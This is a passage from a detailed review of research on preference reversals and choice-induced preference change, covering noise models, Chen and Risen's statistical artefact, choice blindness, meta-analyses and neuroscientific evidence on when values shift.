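Simple errors would also produce some reversals. Suppose that 60 people in 100 truly prefer the safe bet and 40 the long shot, and that everyone gives the wrong answer one time in five when choosing and one time in five when pricing. A person reverses when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. Among the 60, 60 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 9.6 choose correctly and price wrongly, so they choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher. Among the 40, 6.4 give the same pair of answers by choosing wrongly and pricing correctly. That makes 16 reversals in the usual direction, and the same arithmetic gives 16 in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students answered very differently:

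| | Safe bet priced higher | Long shot priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe bet chosen** | Example: 40%. Students: 8.5% | Example: 16%. Students: 42.5% |
| **Long shot chosen** | Example: 16%. Students: 3.1% | Example: 28%. Students: 45.9% |

Changing the 60 to some other number doesn't help. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer the safe bet, r the error rate in choosing and s the error rate in pricing. The share of usual reversals is p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s), and the share of opposite ones is pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

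(2p − 1)(s − r),

which is zero whenever the two error rates are equal.

If the rates differ, the model can produce more reversals in one direction than the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed for this, but found that fitting their students' answers would require p(1 − p) to be about 0.29, and its maximum is 0.25. They then tested the closest possible value, p = 0.5, which again implies equal numbers of reversals in both directions, and easily rejected it.

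The case for noise is stronger if we assume instead that everyone truly prefers the long shot, prices the pair in the wrong order 12% of the time, and chooses by tossing a coin. Then 44% of answers would be reversals in the usual direction and 6% in the other, fairly close to the students' 42.5% and 3.1%. The casino figures fit even better. Patrons who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 87% of the time, compared with 88% for all patrons, so knowing someone's choice barely helped predict their prices. But people who choose by tossing a coin should not report strong preferences or make the same choice repeatedly.

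A more believable version assumes that choices are fairly accurate and that pricing errors lean one way. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that many people know only roughly what a bet is worth. Someone unsure of the bets' values can't sensibly ask more than $4 for the safe bet, since that is the most it can pay, but could ask up to $16 for the long shot without being obviously wrong. Imprecision therefore raises the long shot's price more than the safe bet's.

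If an experimenter asks what chance of winning some fixed prize would be as good as the bet, instead of asking for a price, imprecision should also shift people's answers in the opposite direction and produce the opposite reversal. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, measured how unsure people were and reported reversals of both kinds, as their model of imprecision predicted.

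Noise can even produce what look like circular preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine a person who values two bets equally on average, but whose feelings about the long shot vary more. If offered a sum somewhat above that average, the person chooses the long shot over the money 27% of the time and the safe bet over the money 7% of the time. The chance of a circle in the usual direction is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%, and the chance of the opposite circle is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 3%. So some of the 10% that Tversky and his colleagues attributed to intransitivity could be noise.

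To find out how much noise explains in practice, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people at the University of Warwick answer the same questions repeatedly. The safe bet was an 80% chance of £12 and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and various sums of money, facing each sum four times. From these choices the researchers estimated the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. Each person also stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider that always started at zero, with no mention of buying or selling.

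When the researchers used values inferred from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the median of each person's stated values, 118 people reversed, all but one in the usual direction. Random slips can't plausibly explain why 85 of these people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. The long shot's stated value averaged £18.32, compared with £6.55 inferred from choices. The safe bet's stated value was also a little too high, at £8.87 compared with £8.18, whereas Tversky and his colleagues had found that people sometimes priced it too low.

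So noise explains some reversals, and perhaps some of the lopsidedness, but most of the effect comes from the difference between choosing and stating a value. Collins and James (2015) likewise attribute reversals to both the method of asking and random choice. The imprecision account is harder to separate from Slovic's view, since a person with only a rough idea of a bet's worth still has to settle on a number, and the question can influence which one.

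### Constructed values can be stable

The Warwick data suggest that constructed preferences need not be erratic. People who stated a high value for one long shot tended to state a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.165. People seem to have had one fairly regular way of stating values and another, also fairly regular, way of choosing. The student who kept choosing the safe bet while pricing it below the long shot was consistent in the same way.

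This makes repeated questions less informative than they seem. A woman who rates the chocolate bar 70 every time someone asks may be recalling a stored value, or she may be building the same answer from the same thoughts. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change something that should not affect a stored value, such as the wording of the question or the order in which the woman considers her reasons.

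Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Most people don't need to work out whether they would rather have $10 or $5. Snacks probably fall somewhere in between, since someone who eats chocolate every week has often enjoyed it but has little practice rating how much they like it from 0 to 100.

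## Is the change a statistical artefact, 2010–2021

From Brehm onward, researchers using the free-choice paradigm compared how people's ratings changed for items they chose and items they rejected. Chen and Risen objected that this comparison is unfair because people sort the items into the two groups themselves, whereas researchers testing a drug assign patients to groups at random.

Ratings can drift towards a choice even if preferences haven't changed. Sorting the options into chosen and rejected makes this happen on average, not just in single cases. Suppose two people both rate the chocolate 70 and the orange 62, but only one of them chooses the orange. She probably liked it more than the other person did all along, so her next rating of it will probably be higher than the other person's.

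Chen and Risen's argument assumes that ratings reflect what people like without consistent bias, that ratings contain some error, and that people choose the item they like better more often than not. All three assumptions are also part of most models of choice, including the noise account of preference reversals.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that people's ratings of snacks have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.88. The variance of the ratings is then 100, of which 88 comes from real differences in how much people like the snacks and 12 from error.

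If we know only a snack's rating and the distributions are bell-shaped, the variance of its true value around our best guess is 88 × 12/100 = 10.56. For two snacks with the same rating, these variances add, so the true difference between them has a variance of 21.12 and a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A person who rates two snacks equally therefore usually values one more than the other.

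Suppose that everyone chooses the snack that is truly better for them. The average size of a bell-shaped difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the chosen snack is better by 4.6 × 0.80, or about 3.7 points on average. The new errors in the second ratings average out to zero, so the chosen snack's second rating is also higher by about 3.7 points on average. Because the first ratings were equal, the ratings have spread by about 3.7 points without any change in preference.

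People also make mistakes when choosing. If they pick the better snack only 80% of the time, however much better it is, the expected spreading falls to 3.7 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 2.2 points. It disappears if they choose at random, because random choices contain no information about what they like.

### Old results that fixed values can explain

The same reasoning applies to the children and capuchin monkeys that Egan and colleagues tested. A child who seems to like three stickers equally probably has slight preferences among them, and there are six possible orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. If she chooses A over B and her choice reflects her preference, only ABC, ACB and CAB remain. C ranks above B in two of those three. When she then chooses between B and C, we should expect her to take C about 67% of the time, not 50%, even if rejecting B did not change how much she likes it. Egan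 and colleagues found 63% in children and 60% in monkeys.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated an experiment in which participants' preferences never changed. Ten simulated participants rated 80 items with some error, chose between items with equal ratings, and rated everything again. Across 10,000 repetitions, the ratings of chosen and rejected items spread apart. When one item in a pair had a much higher rating than the other, they hardly spread.

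When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating. When both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, because it should be uncomfortable to give up something good or accept something bad. Error in the ratings can also produce it, because very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when the items are rated again. Among attractive items, this movement adds to the rejected item's fall and offsets the chosen item's rise. Among unattractive items, it adds to the chosen item's rise and offsets the rejected item's fall.

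Comparisons between groups are harder to dismiss, but the artefact can affect them too. For example, some researchers had reported less spreading among Japanese participants than among North Americans. Chen and Risen point out that if the Japanese participants rated items more consistently, or based their choices less on their own liking, their ratings would spread less even if nobody's values changed. Izuma and Murayama are less worried about experiments that randomly assign people to conditions, since the amount of error should then be similar in each condition. The exception is when the treatment itself affects how carefully people rate or choose.

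### Choosing after both ratings

To measure the artefact directly, Chen and Risen had some people choose after both ratings (rate-rate-choose) instead of between them (the usual rate-choose-rate). In their first experiment, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 postcard-sized art prints, made six choices between pairs of prints, ranked the original 15 again and made six more choices. Everyone chose once between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them between the two rankings and half after both.

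The students who chose after both rankings couldn't have been reacting to their choice, because they had not made it yet and did not know it was coming. Yet by the second ranking, the print they would later choose had gained 1.75 ranks on the one they would reject. Among students who chose between the rankings, the gain was 2.20 ranks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chen and Risen also analysed the data in a way that had been common since Brehm. In the usual-order group, they dropped the students who had chosen their 9th-ranked print, then compared the rest with the whole control group. This produced a statistically significant "effect" of choosing (p = 0.046).

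Perhaps the students had little to justify, since they made 12 choices and would receive only one of the posters they had chosen. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 people that they would definitely receive the print they chose. This time, the choice seemed to make more difference:

| Experiment | Choice between rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 choices, one poster | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks | 0.45 |
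| Chosen print guaranteed | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks | 1.00 |

The difference in the second experiment was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but later experiments also found more spreading when the choice came between the ratings. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, for instance, reports average spreading of 5.03 points in that order and 2.64 in the control order. Izuma and colleagues scanned people's brains as they rated foods, and found the same pattern in the ratings and in the activity of the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward. The scans help answer one of Chen and Risen's objections to earlier imaging research, that brain activity is just another imperfect measure of liking and can spread for the same statistical reason. But the effect on ratings was again weak, and significant only in a one-tailed test.

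The spreading in the control group may reflect measurement error, but it would also appear if people's values really changed between the two rankings, before they made any choice, and stayed changed until they chose. Chen and Risen argue that changing values cannot explain all of the spreading, because the first ranking still helped predict choices after controlling for the second.

Their own numbers offer little support for this. In the control group of the first experiment, 31 students ranked the two prints in the same order both times, and 28 of them (90%) then chose the print they had ranked higher the second time. Nine students reversed the order, and eight of them (89%) chose the print they had ranked higher the second time. If the first ranking had contained useful information that the second lacked, those nine should have gone against their second ranking more often. (Nine people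 are too few to rule that out, of course.)

So the control is better at isolating the effect of choosing than at showing that values are fixed. It may also make that effect look smaller than it is. In the control order, the choice comes right after the second rating, so a passing craving for salt might influence both but not the first rating. That would increase spreading in the control group, which is subtracted to estimate the effect of choosing.

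### A theorem that goes too far

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed values must produce positive spreading whenever their three assumptions hold, however far apart the first ratings are. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this conclusion is false.

Large gaps between ratings tend to shrink when people rate the items again, because error in the first ratings is more likely to have widened a large gap than narrowed it. Chen and Risen mistakenly assumed that two items first rated 15 points apart would, on average, be 15 points apart the second time.

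Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove the point with a small model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but produces negative rather than positive spreading. One option has a true value of 1, 2 or 3, and the other has a true value of 2, 3 or 4, with each value equally likely. A rating is one point too high with probability β, one point too low with the same probability, and otherwise correct. If the second option's rating is 2 points above the first option's, the gap at the next rating averages 2/(1 + β). With β = 0.2, that is about 1.67. If people also choose the worse option 10% of the time, the expected spreading is −0.2.

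The snack illustration behaves in the same way. When two snacks have ratings D points apart, the true gap averages 0.88 × D, with the same standard deviation of 4.6. If people always choose the better snack, fixed values give these results:

| Gap between first ratings | Expected spreading |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.7 |
| 4 points | 2.5 |
| 8 points | 0.3 |
| 15 points | −1.7 |

When two snacks are rated 15 points apart, almost everyone chooses the one they rated higher, so the choice adds very little information about their preferences. The remaining effect is that the gap shrinks by 12% of 15, or 1.8 points. When the ratings are equal, there is no gap to shrink, so all of the spreading comes from the information the choice adds.

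Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that Chen and Risen's conclusion holds for items with equal ratings, provided that the errors in the ratings and choices are independent and that equal ratings don't guarantee equal liking. When one item is truly better, the expected spreading is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the chance of choosing the better item and the chance of choosing the worse one. Both factors are positive, so the expected spreading is too. This case matters most in practice because many experiments deliberately pair items with equal or nearly equal ratings.

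Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the traditional experiment is flawed, but they argue that if fixed values can produce negative spreading, then decades of positive results probably reflect a real effect, unless researchers left their negative results unpublished. Their argument would be more convincing if the experiments had used a wide range of rating gaps. In the snack illustration, the artefact stays positive up to a gap of about 8.6 points, almost a full standard deviation of the ratings. In Lee and Pezzulo's pooled data, spreading is positive for close pairs and slightly negative for the others, which is the pattern fixed values would produce.

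Brehm's analysis has a related problem. He corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the middle, but his main analysis covered only people who had chosen the item they rated higher. Suppose the first ratings in the snack illustration are 8 points apart. The second ratings will be 7.0 points apart on average across everyone, but 7.6 points apart among people who chose the higher-rated snack. Correcting only for the movement towards the middle leaves an apparent gain of 0.6 points, which comes entirely from excluding people who chose the lower-rated snack.

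### Choosing without seeing the options

Another way to avoid the artefact is to make sure that a choice reveals nothing about what a person likes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see consciously. The screen actually showed only strings of meaningless symbols. Participants then pressed a button to indicate whether they preferred the left or right destination. After each choice, the computer displayed two destinations and marked the one the person had supposedly chosen. The researchers analysed pairs in which the person had given both destinations the same rating.

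When the participants rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the places they thought they had chosen and did not change for the others. In two further experiments, with 39 other people, a computer openly made the choices, and neither set of ratings changed. Fixed values can't explain a rise after blind choices, since chance determined which destination each person "chose". However, the evidence is not strong, because although the rise for chosen places was significant, the difference between chosen and rejected places was only marginally so (p < 0.10).

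If the effect is real, it is also a problem for the idea that people change their values only while deciding. The participants did not know which two destinations they were choosing between, so they could not have thought about them during the choice, and the change must have come afterwards. Sharot and colleagues point out that both dissonance and Bem's self-perception theory could explain it. The participants believed that their choices reflected an unconscious preference, so they would have had reason to infer that they liked the chosen place.

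Cho describes four similar experiments with faces, by Nakamura and Kawabata. People liked faces more after blindly choosing them as the ones they preferred. Their liking did not change when the task was to choose the face they liked less, or the rounder one. This fits Bem's theory, because people can't infer whether they like a face from having picked it as the rounder one. But in the last experiment, the researchers told people right after they chose that the choices had really been random, and liking still rose. People who believed this had no good reason to infer a preference from their choice.

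Egan and colleagues also repeated their research with choices that could not reflect what the children or monkeys liked. Izuma and Murayama consider the method sound but are not convinced by the results. To find out whether the children's preferences had changed, the researchers had them make another blind choice, which can't reveal a preference. The monkeys instead made ten ordinary choices, but if choosing changes preferences, each one could have changed the monkeys' preferences again.

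Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to avoid the artefact without deceiving participants. They took two items that a person had rated equally and paired one with a higher-rated item and the other with a lower-rated one. The person would probably reject the first item and choose the second, without ever comparing the two. Izuma and Murayama note that the artefact can return if researchers discard cases in which people choose unexpectedly, as the team did in its main analysis. But when the team kept every case, the item it expected people to choose still rose in preference relative to the other.

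### Swapping what people chose

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people make real choices and then gave some of them the wrong item. They first tried this in 2005. Participants looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Most of the time, people did not notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness, and they have since found it with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, moral opinions, and voting intentions a week before a national election.

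In the 2013 experiment, 40 people chose between 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of the pairs. Participants explained their choice and rated both faces. They then chose between all 15 pairs again, without swaps, and finally rated each face on its own. They detected only a third of the swaps, including those they first mentioned when the researchers questioned them at the end.

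| First choice | Chose the same face again | Final lead of the face first chosen (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| Swap | 56.6% | 0.2 |
| Swap, not detected | 43.8% | 0.09 |

When people had not noticed the swap, they later chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time. Most of the difference in the final ratings came from increased liking for that face, and ratings of the face they had originally chosen did not fall significantly.

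This is better evidence of real change than ordinary spreading, because the experimenter decided which choices to reverse. If people had fixed preferences and made occasional errors, they should have returned to their original choice about as often after a swap as without one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. People held the swapped photograph and gave reasons for liking it before they rated it, and giving reasons may have made them like the face more. In the second round, some people may also have tried to be consistent by picking the face they remembered receiving, but this is a weaker explanation for the final ratings, when they saw each face on its own.

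As in the blind-choice experiment, preferences changed after the choice, and the change depended on a mistaken belief about what the person had chosen. This shows that preferences can change, but it does not directly support the idea that people change them by thinking harder before they choose.

### When choosing changes nothing

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences*, tested whether choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again. They used lotteries with real payments and did not deceive anyone. One lottery paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between it and an obviously worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but a 27% chance of the larger one, while others chose between it and an obviously better one, such as one with a 37% chance. Almost everyone who wants more money will choose the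 original lottery over the worse one and reject it for the better one, so the researchers could control what people chose.

The participants then chose between the same lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, in this case a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing a lottery makes people value it more, those who had chosen the original lottery should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it.

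Across eight later choices, people who had chosen the target lotteries picked them about as often as people who had rejected them (6.05 versus 6.02 times on average). The analysis covered 586 people and excluded 132 who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

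This is strong evidence that choosing alone doesn't always raise the value of what people choose, but much weaker evidence against dissonance or re-evaluation. Choosing between a 32% chance and a 27% chance of the same prize involves no conflict, leaves nothing to regret and gives people no reason to reconsider what they want. Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test harder choices, in which each option has something the other lacks. They also told people every prize and probability, whereas people who see only the name of a holiday destination have to imagine almost everything about it.

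### Memory and time

The artefact could explain why Lieberman and colleagues found as much spreading in people with amnesia as in people without it. Chen and Risen compare these patients to their own control group, who had not yet made a choice and so could not remember one either. The control group's ratings spread anyway. The patients' preferences may therefore not have changed at all, so their results no longer show that preferences can change without memory of the choice.

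Later research, including *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017), suggests that memory does matter. Cho describes a 2018 experiment by Hagège and colleagues with famous travel destinations, in which preferences changed more when people remembered what they had chosen. After the choices, the researchers showed participants statements that were neutral or were meant to strengthen or weaken their sense of being consistent people. The link with memory was absent only among those who saw the weakening statements.

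If the change depends on remembering the choice, that would favour explanations, such as Bem's, in which the change happens after the choice. But people may remember some choices better because they liked one option much more. In those pairs, the true gap in liking is larger, and so is the artefact. A fair test would need to control for the artefact separately in remembered and forgotten choices.

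A similar problem makes it hard to tell how long the change lasts. Izuma and Murayama discuss a 2012 experiment in which Sharot and other researchers tested people on the day they made their choices and again three years later. As a control, the participants made other choices after the final ratings. The effect was significant on the first day. But choices made three years apart may contain different amounts of error, and so produce artefacts of different sizes. Izuma and Murayama add that the researchers did not report a significant difference from the control at the later test. The evidence for lasting effects of choice on preferences is therefore weaker than the evidence for immediate ones.

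### How much of the effect remains

A meta-analysis of 18 studies, without controls for the artefact, estimated the effect at 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Izuma and Murayama later combined four studies with suitable controls and got 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. They concluded that choosing does change preferences, but by much less than psychologists had thought.

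By 2021, there were many more studies to combine. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the free-choice paradigm designed to avoid the artefact. They estimated the effect at d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. If two groups had similar bell-shaped distributions and their averages differed by that much, a random person from the group with the effect would show more spreading than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

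Enisman and colleagues used several methods, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect comes from a few chance findings. The estimate could still be too high, since tests for publication bias can miss unpublished studies. It also depends on how well each study corrected for the artefact, and Izuma and Murayama showed that a design can appear to remove the artefact without doing so.

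Experiments that measured spreading in both orders give a better estimate of how much of the original effect is real than dividing 0.40 by 0.61. That ratio, about two thirds, isn't a valid estimate because the two figures come from different experiments and their standard deviations may differ. In Chen and Risen's two experiments, the control group showed 80% and 48% as much spreading as the group that chose between rankings. In Lee and Daunizeau's experiment with snacks, it was 52%. So in typical experiments with close pairs, roughly half of the raw spreading, and sometimes much more, would appear even if choosing had no effect on later ratings.

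The rest is probably a real effect of choosing. Noise in the first ratings cannot explain why spreading is greater when the choice comes between the ratings, or why people come to prefer faces they had rejected. Psychologists have commonly attributed this effect to dissonance, as Lee and Holyoak (2023) note, but the comparison with the control group does not show whether the effect arises before or after the decision.

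## Evidence that values change before the choice, 2004–2024

If people revise their values while deciding, the change should appear before they commit to an option. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for this change in choices between two job offers.

They asked 80 students at UCLA to imagine that they were about to graduate and were interviewing for jobs in marketing. Before seeing any offer, the students rated features a job might have, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable), and said how much each kind of feature mattered to them. After an unrelated task, they read offers from two department store chains:

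| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

Half the students also read that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial area, and the other half read the reverse. Most students chose the job with the better location. Splendor was chosen by 92% of students when it had the better location, and Bonnie's Best by 72% when it did. The students then rated the features in the table again, and their ratings had moved in favour of the job they had chosen. The shift is odd because good restaurants near the office don't make a short commute any more or less pleasant.

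Simon and his colleagues explain the shift with a network in which support for a job and support for its features influence each other. A good location adds support for Splendor. That support then strengthens everything else in Splendor's favour, such as the short commute, and weakens whatever favours its rival. These changes feed back into the support for each job until one is clearly ahead. On this account, the shift in ratings is part of how people reach a decision, so it should begin before they decide.

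A second experiment, with another 80 students, tested the timing. This time there was no difference in location, but the students read that a corporation might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs, so they should put off deciding. While they waited, they rated the features again, and only then said which job they were leaning towards. (Asking for a leaning first might have committed them to it.) They then learned that there would be no buyout, made their choice and rated everything once more. In these average scores, higher numbers favour Splendor:

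| Final choice | Students | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | 40 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 36 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Students who chose Bonnie's Best had made three quarters of their shift while still waiting to choose. For those who chose Splendor, none of these changes was statistically significant. When the researchers also weighted each feature by its importance, the Splendor group did shift reliably, but only after choosing, as Festinger would have predicted. The evidence for an early shift therefore comes from the 40 students who chose Bonnie's Best, and their choice was hypothetical.

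Chen and Risen's statistical artefact arises when researchers pair items according to each person's first ratings. It is less of a problem here than in most free-choice experiments because everyone saw the same two offers. If values were fixed and errors were independent, students who later chose Bonnie's Best should have favoured it as strongly before the offers as while waiting. But the errors may not have been independent of the choice. A student who had just rated cubicles a little too favourably might have leaned towards Bonnie's Best to stay consistent with her answers.

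Simon and colleagues also say that their results are not evidence of preference reversals. Participants changed their views of how good or bad each feature was and how much it mattered, but nobody came to prefer a lower salary to a higher one.

### Brain activity and eye movements during the choice

Early imaging experiments mostly compared brain activity during the two rating tasks. In 2011, Jarcho, Berkman and Lieberman looked at activity during the choices instead. *Neurochronometry of choice-induced preference changes* (Davydova, Sheronova and colleagues, 2023) cites this experiment and a similar one from 2013 as evidence that activity during difficult choices predicts how much ratings will later change.

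Neither experiment controlled for the artefact, as Izuma and Murayama point out, so the brain activity may simply have reflected differences in liking that the first ratings missed.

In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences* (2019), Voigt, Murawski and colleagues added a control set of choices, made too late to affect the prices participants gave. The 22 participants said how much they would pay for each of 292 snacks, chose one snack from each of 60 pairs, priced all the snacks again, and then chose from 60 new pairs as the control. During hard choices in the first set, activity in the precuneus and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory and decision-making, predicted later price changes. Activity during the control set had no significant relationship with the price changes. These results offer some evidence that values change during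 the choice, but a significant effect in one set and not the other is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the sets.

The prices people were willing to pay changed reliably only for snacks they remembered choosing or rejecting, which seems to suggest that values change after the choice. Voigt and colleagues suggest instead that the snacks whose values change most during a choice also leave the strongest memories. They allow that values may change both during and after the choice.

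People took about 1.7 seconds to make a hard choice, and brain scans of this kind are too slow to separate what happens just before a button press from what happens just after. Voigt and colleagues therefore recorded eye movements before each response. On average, people looked at the snack they went on to choose for 694 milliseconds and at the other for 635. When this difference was larger, they later put a higher price on the chosen snack, even after the researchers controlled for the price they had first given it.

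This is the most direct evidence on timing in the experiment, but it is weak. The estimate is 1.6 times its standard error, which is borderline at best, even in a one-tailed test. The researchers also concede that this analysis doesn't correct for the artefact, so people may simply look longer at a snack they already like more than their first price indicated.

Brain-wave recordings provide more precise timing. *Neural Mechanisms of Cognitive Dissonance (Revised)* (Colosio, Shestakova and colleagues, 2017) found that harder choices produced a larger negative wave over the front and centre of the head, similar to the one that follows a mistake. People with a larger wave also tended to change their ratings more. But the wave peaked about 60 milliseconds after the button press, according to Davydova and colleagues, so it could reflect either conflict that had built up during the decision or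 an immediate reaction to having made it.

### Does attention raise value?

To test whether looking at an option makes people value it more, researchers have to control people's attention. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues did this with two clouds of flickering dots, which they asked 61 people to imagine as fish surfacing in two ponds. About half of them chose a pond to fish in and earned points for the number of fish that surfaced next. The others judged which pond had more fish on average.

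Just before the clouds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that it carried no information about the ponds, but it still drew their eyes. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated how many more dots one side needed for people to pick both sides equally often. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted this balance point by 11.0 dots among people choosing a pond and by 8.0 among people judging the numbers.

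Both groups saw the same kind of display, so most of the effect probably comes from attention making the dots seem more numerous. Pleskac and his colleagues attribute the remaining 3 dots of the effect (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7) to a change in value. People choosing a pond were also somewhat less sensitive to the number of dots, which could have made them easier to sway. When the researchers compared only people with similar sensitivity, the difference fell to about 2 dots but remained above zero.

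A second experiment, with 63 students, showed the clouds one at a time in the centre of the screen, so the students didn't have to look from side to side. The researchers varied how long each cloud stayed visible. Increasing one cloud's share of the viewing time from a third to three quarters shifted the balance point by 39.3 dots for choices and 32.9 for judgements.

This is good causal evidence that attention affects choices by more than its effect on perception. It's less clear that it changes what people value. Pleskac and colleagues inferred value from choices and did not ask people to rate the options before and afterwards. Their model is a drift-diffusion model in which people discount whichever option they are not looking at. Leaving out the noise, evidence for the option in view builds at the rate

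c × (value of the option in view − θ × value of the other option),

where c sets the speed and θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the woman's values stay fixed at 70 for the chocolate and 62 for the orange, with θ = 0.8 and c = 1. Evidence for the chocolate builds at a rate of 70 − 0.8 × 62 = 20.4 while she looks at the chocolate, and evidence for the orange builds at a rate of 62 − 0.8 × 70 = 6 while she looks at the orange. If she spends 80% of her time looking at the orange, the average rates are 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for the orange and 0.2 × 20.4 = 4.1 for the chocolate. She will tend to take the orange even though she still values the chocolate more.

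Attention may have temporarily raised the orange's value or given a fixed value more weight. The choice alone can't show which. It would help to know whether she still rates the orange more highly after she stops looking at it.

### Disturbing the brain after the choice

In two experiments published in 2015, researchers interfered with brain activity after people had chosen. Mengarelli and colleagues passed a weak electric current over the left prefrontal cortex. Izuma and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the posterior medial frontal cortex, which helps detect conflicts and errors. Both kinds of stimulation reduced the preference change.

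The obvious interpretation is that people reduce dissonance after choosing and the stimulation interrupted this process. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau propose instead that people may have already revised their values while choosing, and that the stimulation may have disturbed the new values before the second rating.

In *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes*, Rybina, Colosio and colleagues (2023) stimulated the posterior medial frontal cortex before the choice. Seventeen people received 20 minutes of a current meant to reduce activity there and, in a session a week apart, a brief sham treatment that felt the same. The real current reduced the change in ratings, but only for rejected items and only when the researchers compared those items directly. In 19 other people, a current meant to increase activity had no significant effect.

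Even a clearer result would not have shown when preferences changed. The current stopped before people began choosing, so it could affect their choices only if its effects lasted, and those effects might then have lasted until the second rating too. During that rating, the screen showed people which items they had chosen or rejected, so they could also have adjusted their ratings then to match their choices. Brief magnetic pulses timed to particular moments in the choice would be a better test, but Davydova and colleagues knew of no such experiment in 2023.

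### Certainty and confidence

Lee and Daunizeau looked for evidence in the size of the change. If people reconsider their values because a choice is difficult, they should do so more when they are unsure what the options are worth to them, so spreading should fall as value certainty rises. If reconsidering moves the values further apart, it should also make people more confident, so spreading should rise with choice confidence. Lee and Daunizeau derived the opposite predictions from dissonance theory.

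They had 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks, state how certain they were of each rating, and choose one snack from each of 54 pairs, stating their confidence after every choice. The 65 people who did the tasks in the usual order showed the average spreading of 5.0 points mentioned earlier, and the 58 who did them in the control order showed 2.6.

This table gives the relationships in the usual order, in standard deviations of spreading for each standard deviation of the other measurement:

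| Measurement | Relationship with spreading | Stronger than in the control order? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first ratings | −0.295 | Yes (p = 0.004) |
| Value certainty | −0.065 | Not significantly (p = 0.096) |
| Choice confidence | +0.200 | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.049) |

All three relationships are in the direction Lee and Daunizeau predicted. But the relationship with confidence was only 0.044 stronger than in the control group, whose choices could not have influenced their ratings. It must therefore have been about 0.156 in that group, more than three quarters of its size in the usual order. The later ratings also predicted choices 10.3 percentage points better than the earlier ones in the usual order, but they did so by about 6.7 points in the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the rise in certainty from the first rating to the second (p = 0.17) or in the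 improvement in predicting confidence (p = 0.58).

The failed comparison for value certainty matters most. A defender of dissonance theory can say that people report their confidence after choosing, when they may already have talked themselves into feeling sure. Lee and Daunizeau find this paradoxical, because dissonance in this setting amounts to a lack of confidence. They add that the defender's argument can't explain the result for value certainty, which people reported before they chose. That is a fair answer, but the relationship it relies on was not significantly stronger than in the control group.

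Their derivation from dissonance theory is also disputable, because someone who is certain that two options are equally good has little to regret whichever she chooses. Bem's self-perception theory, like re-evaluation, predicts less spreading when people are more certain.

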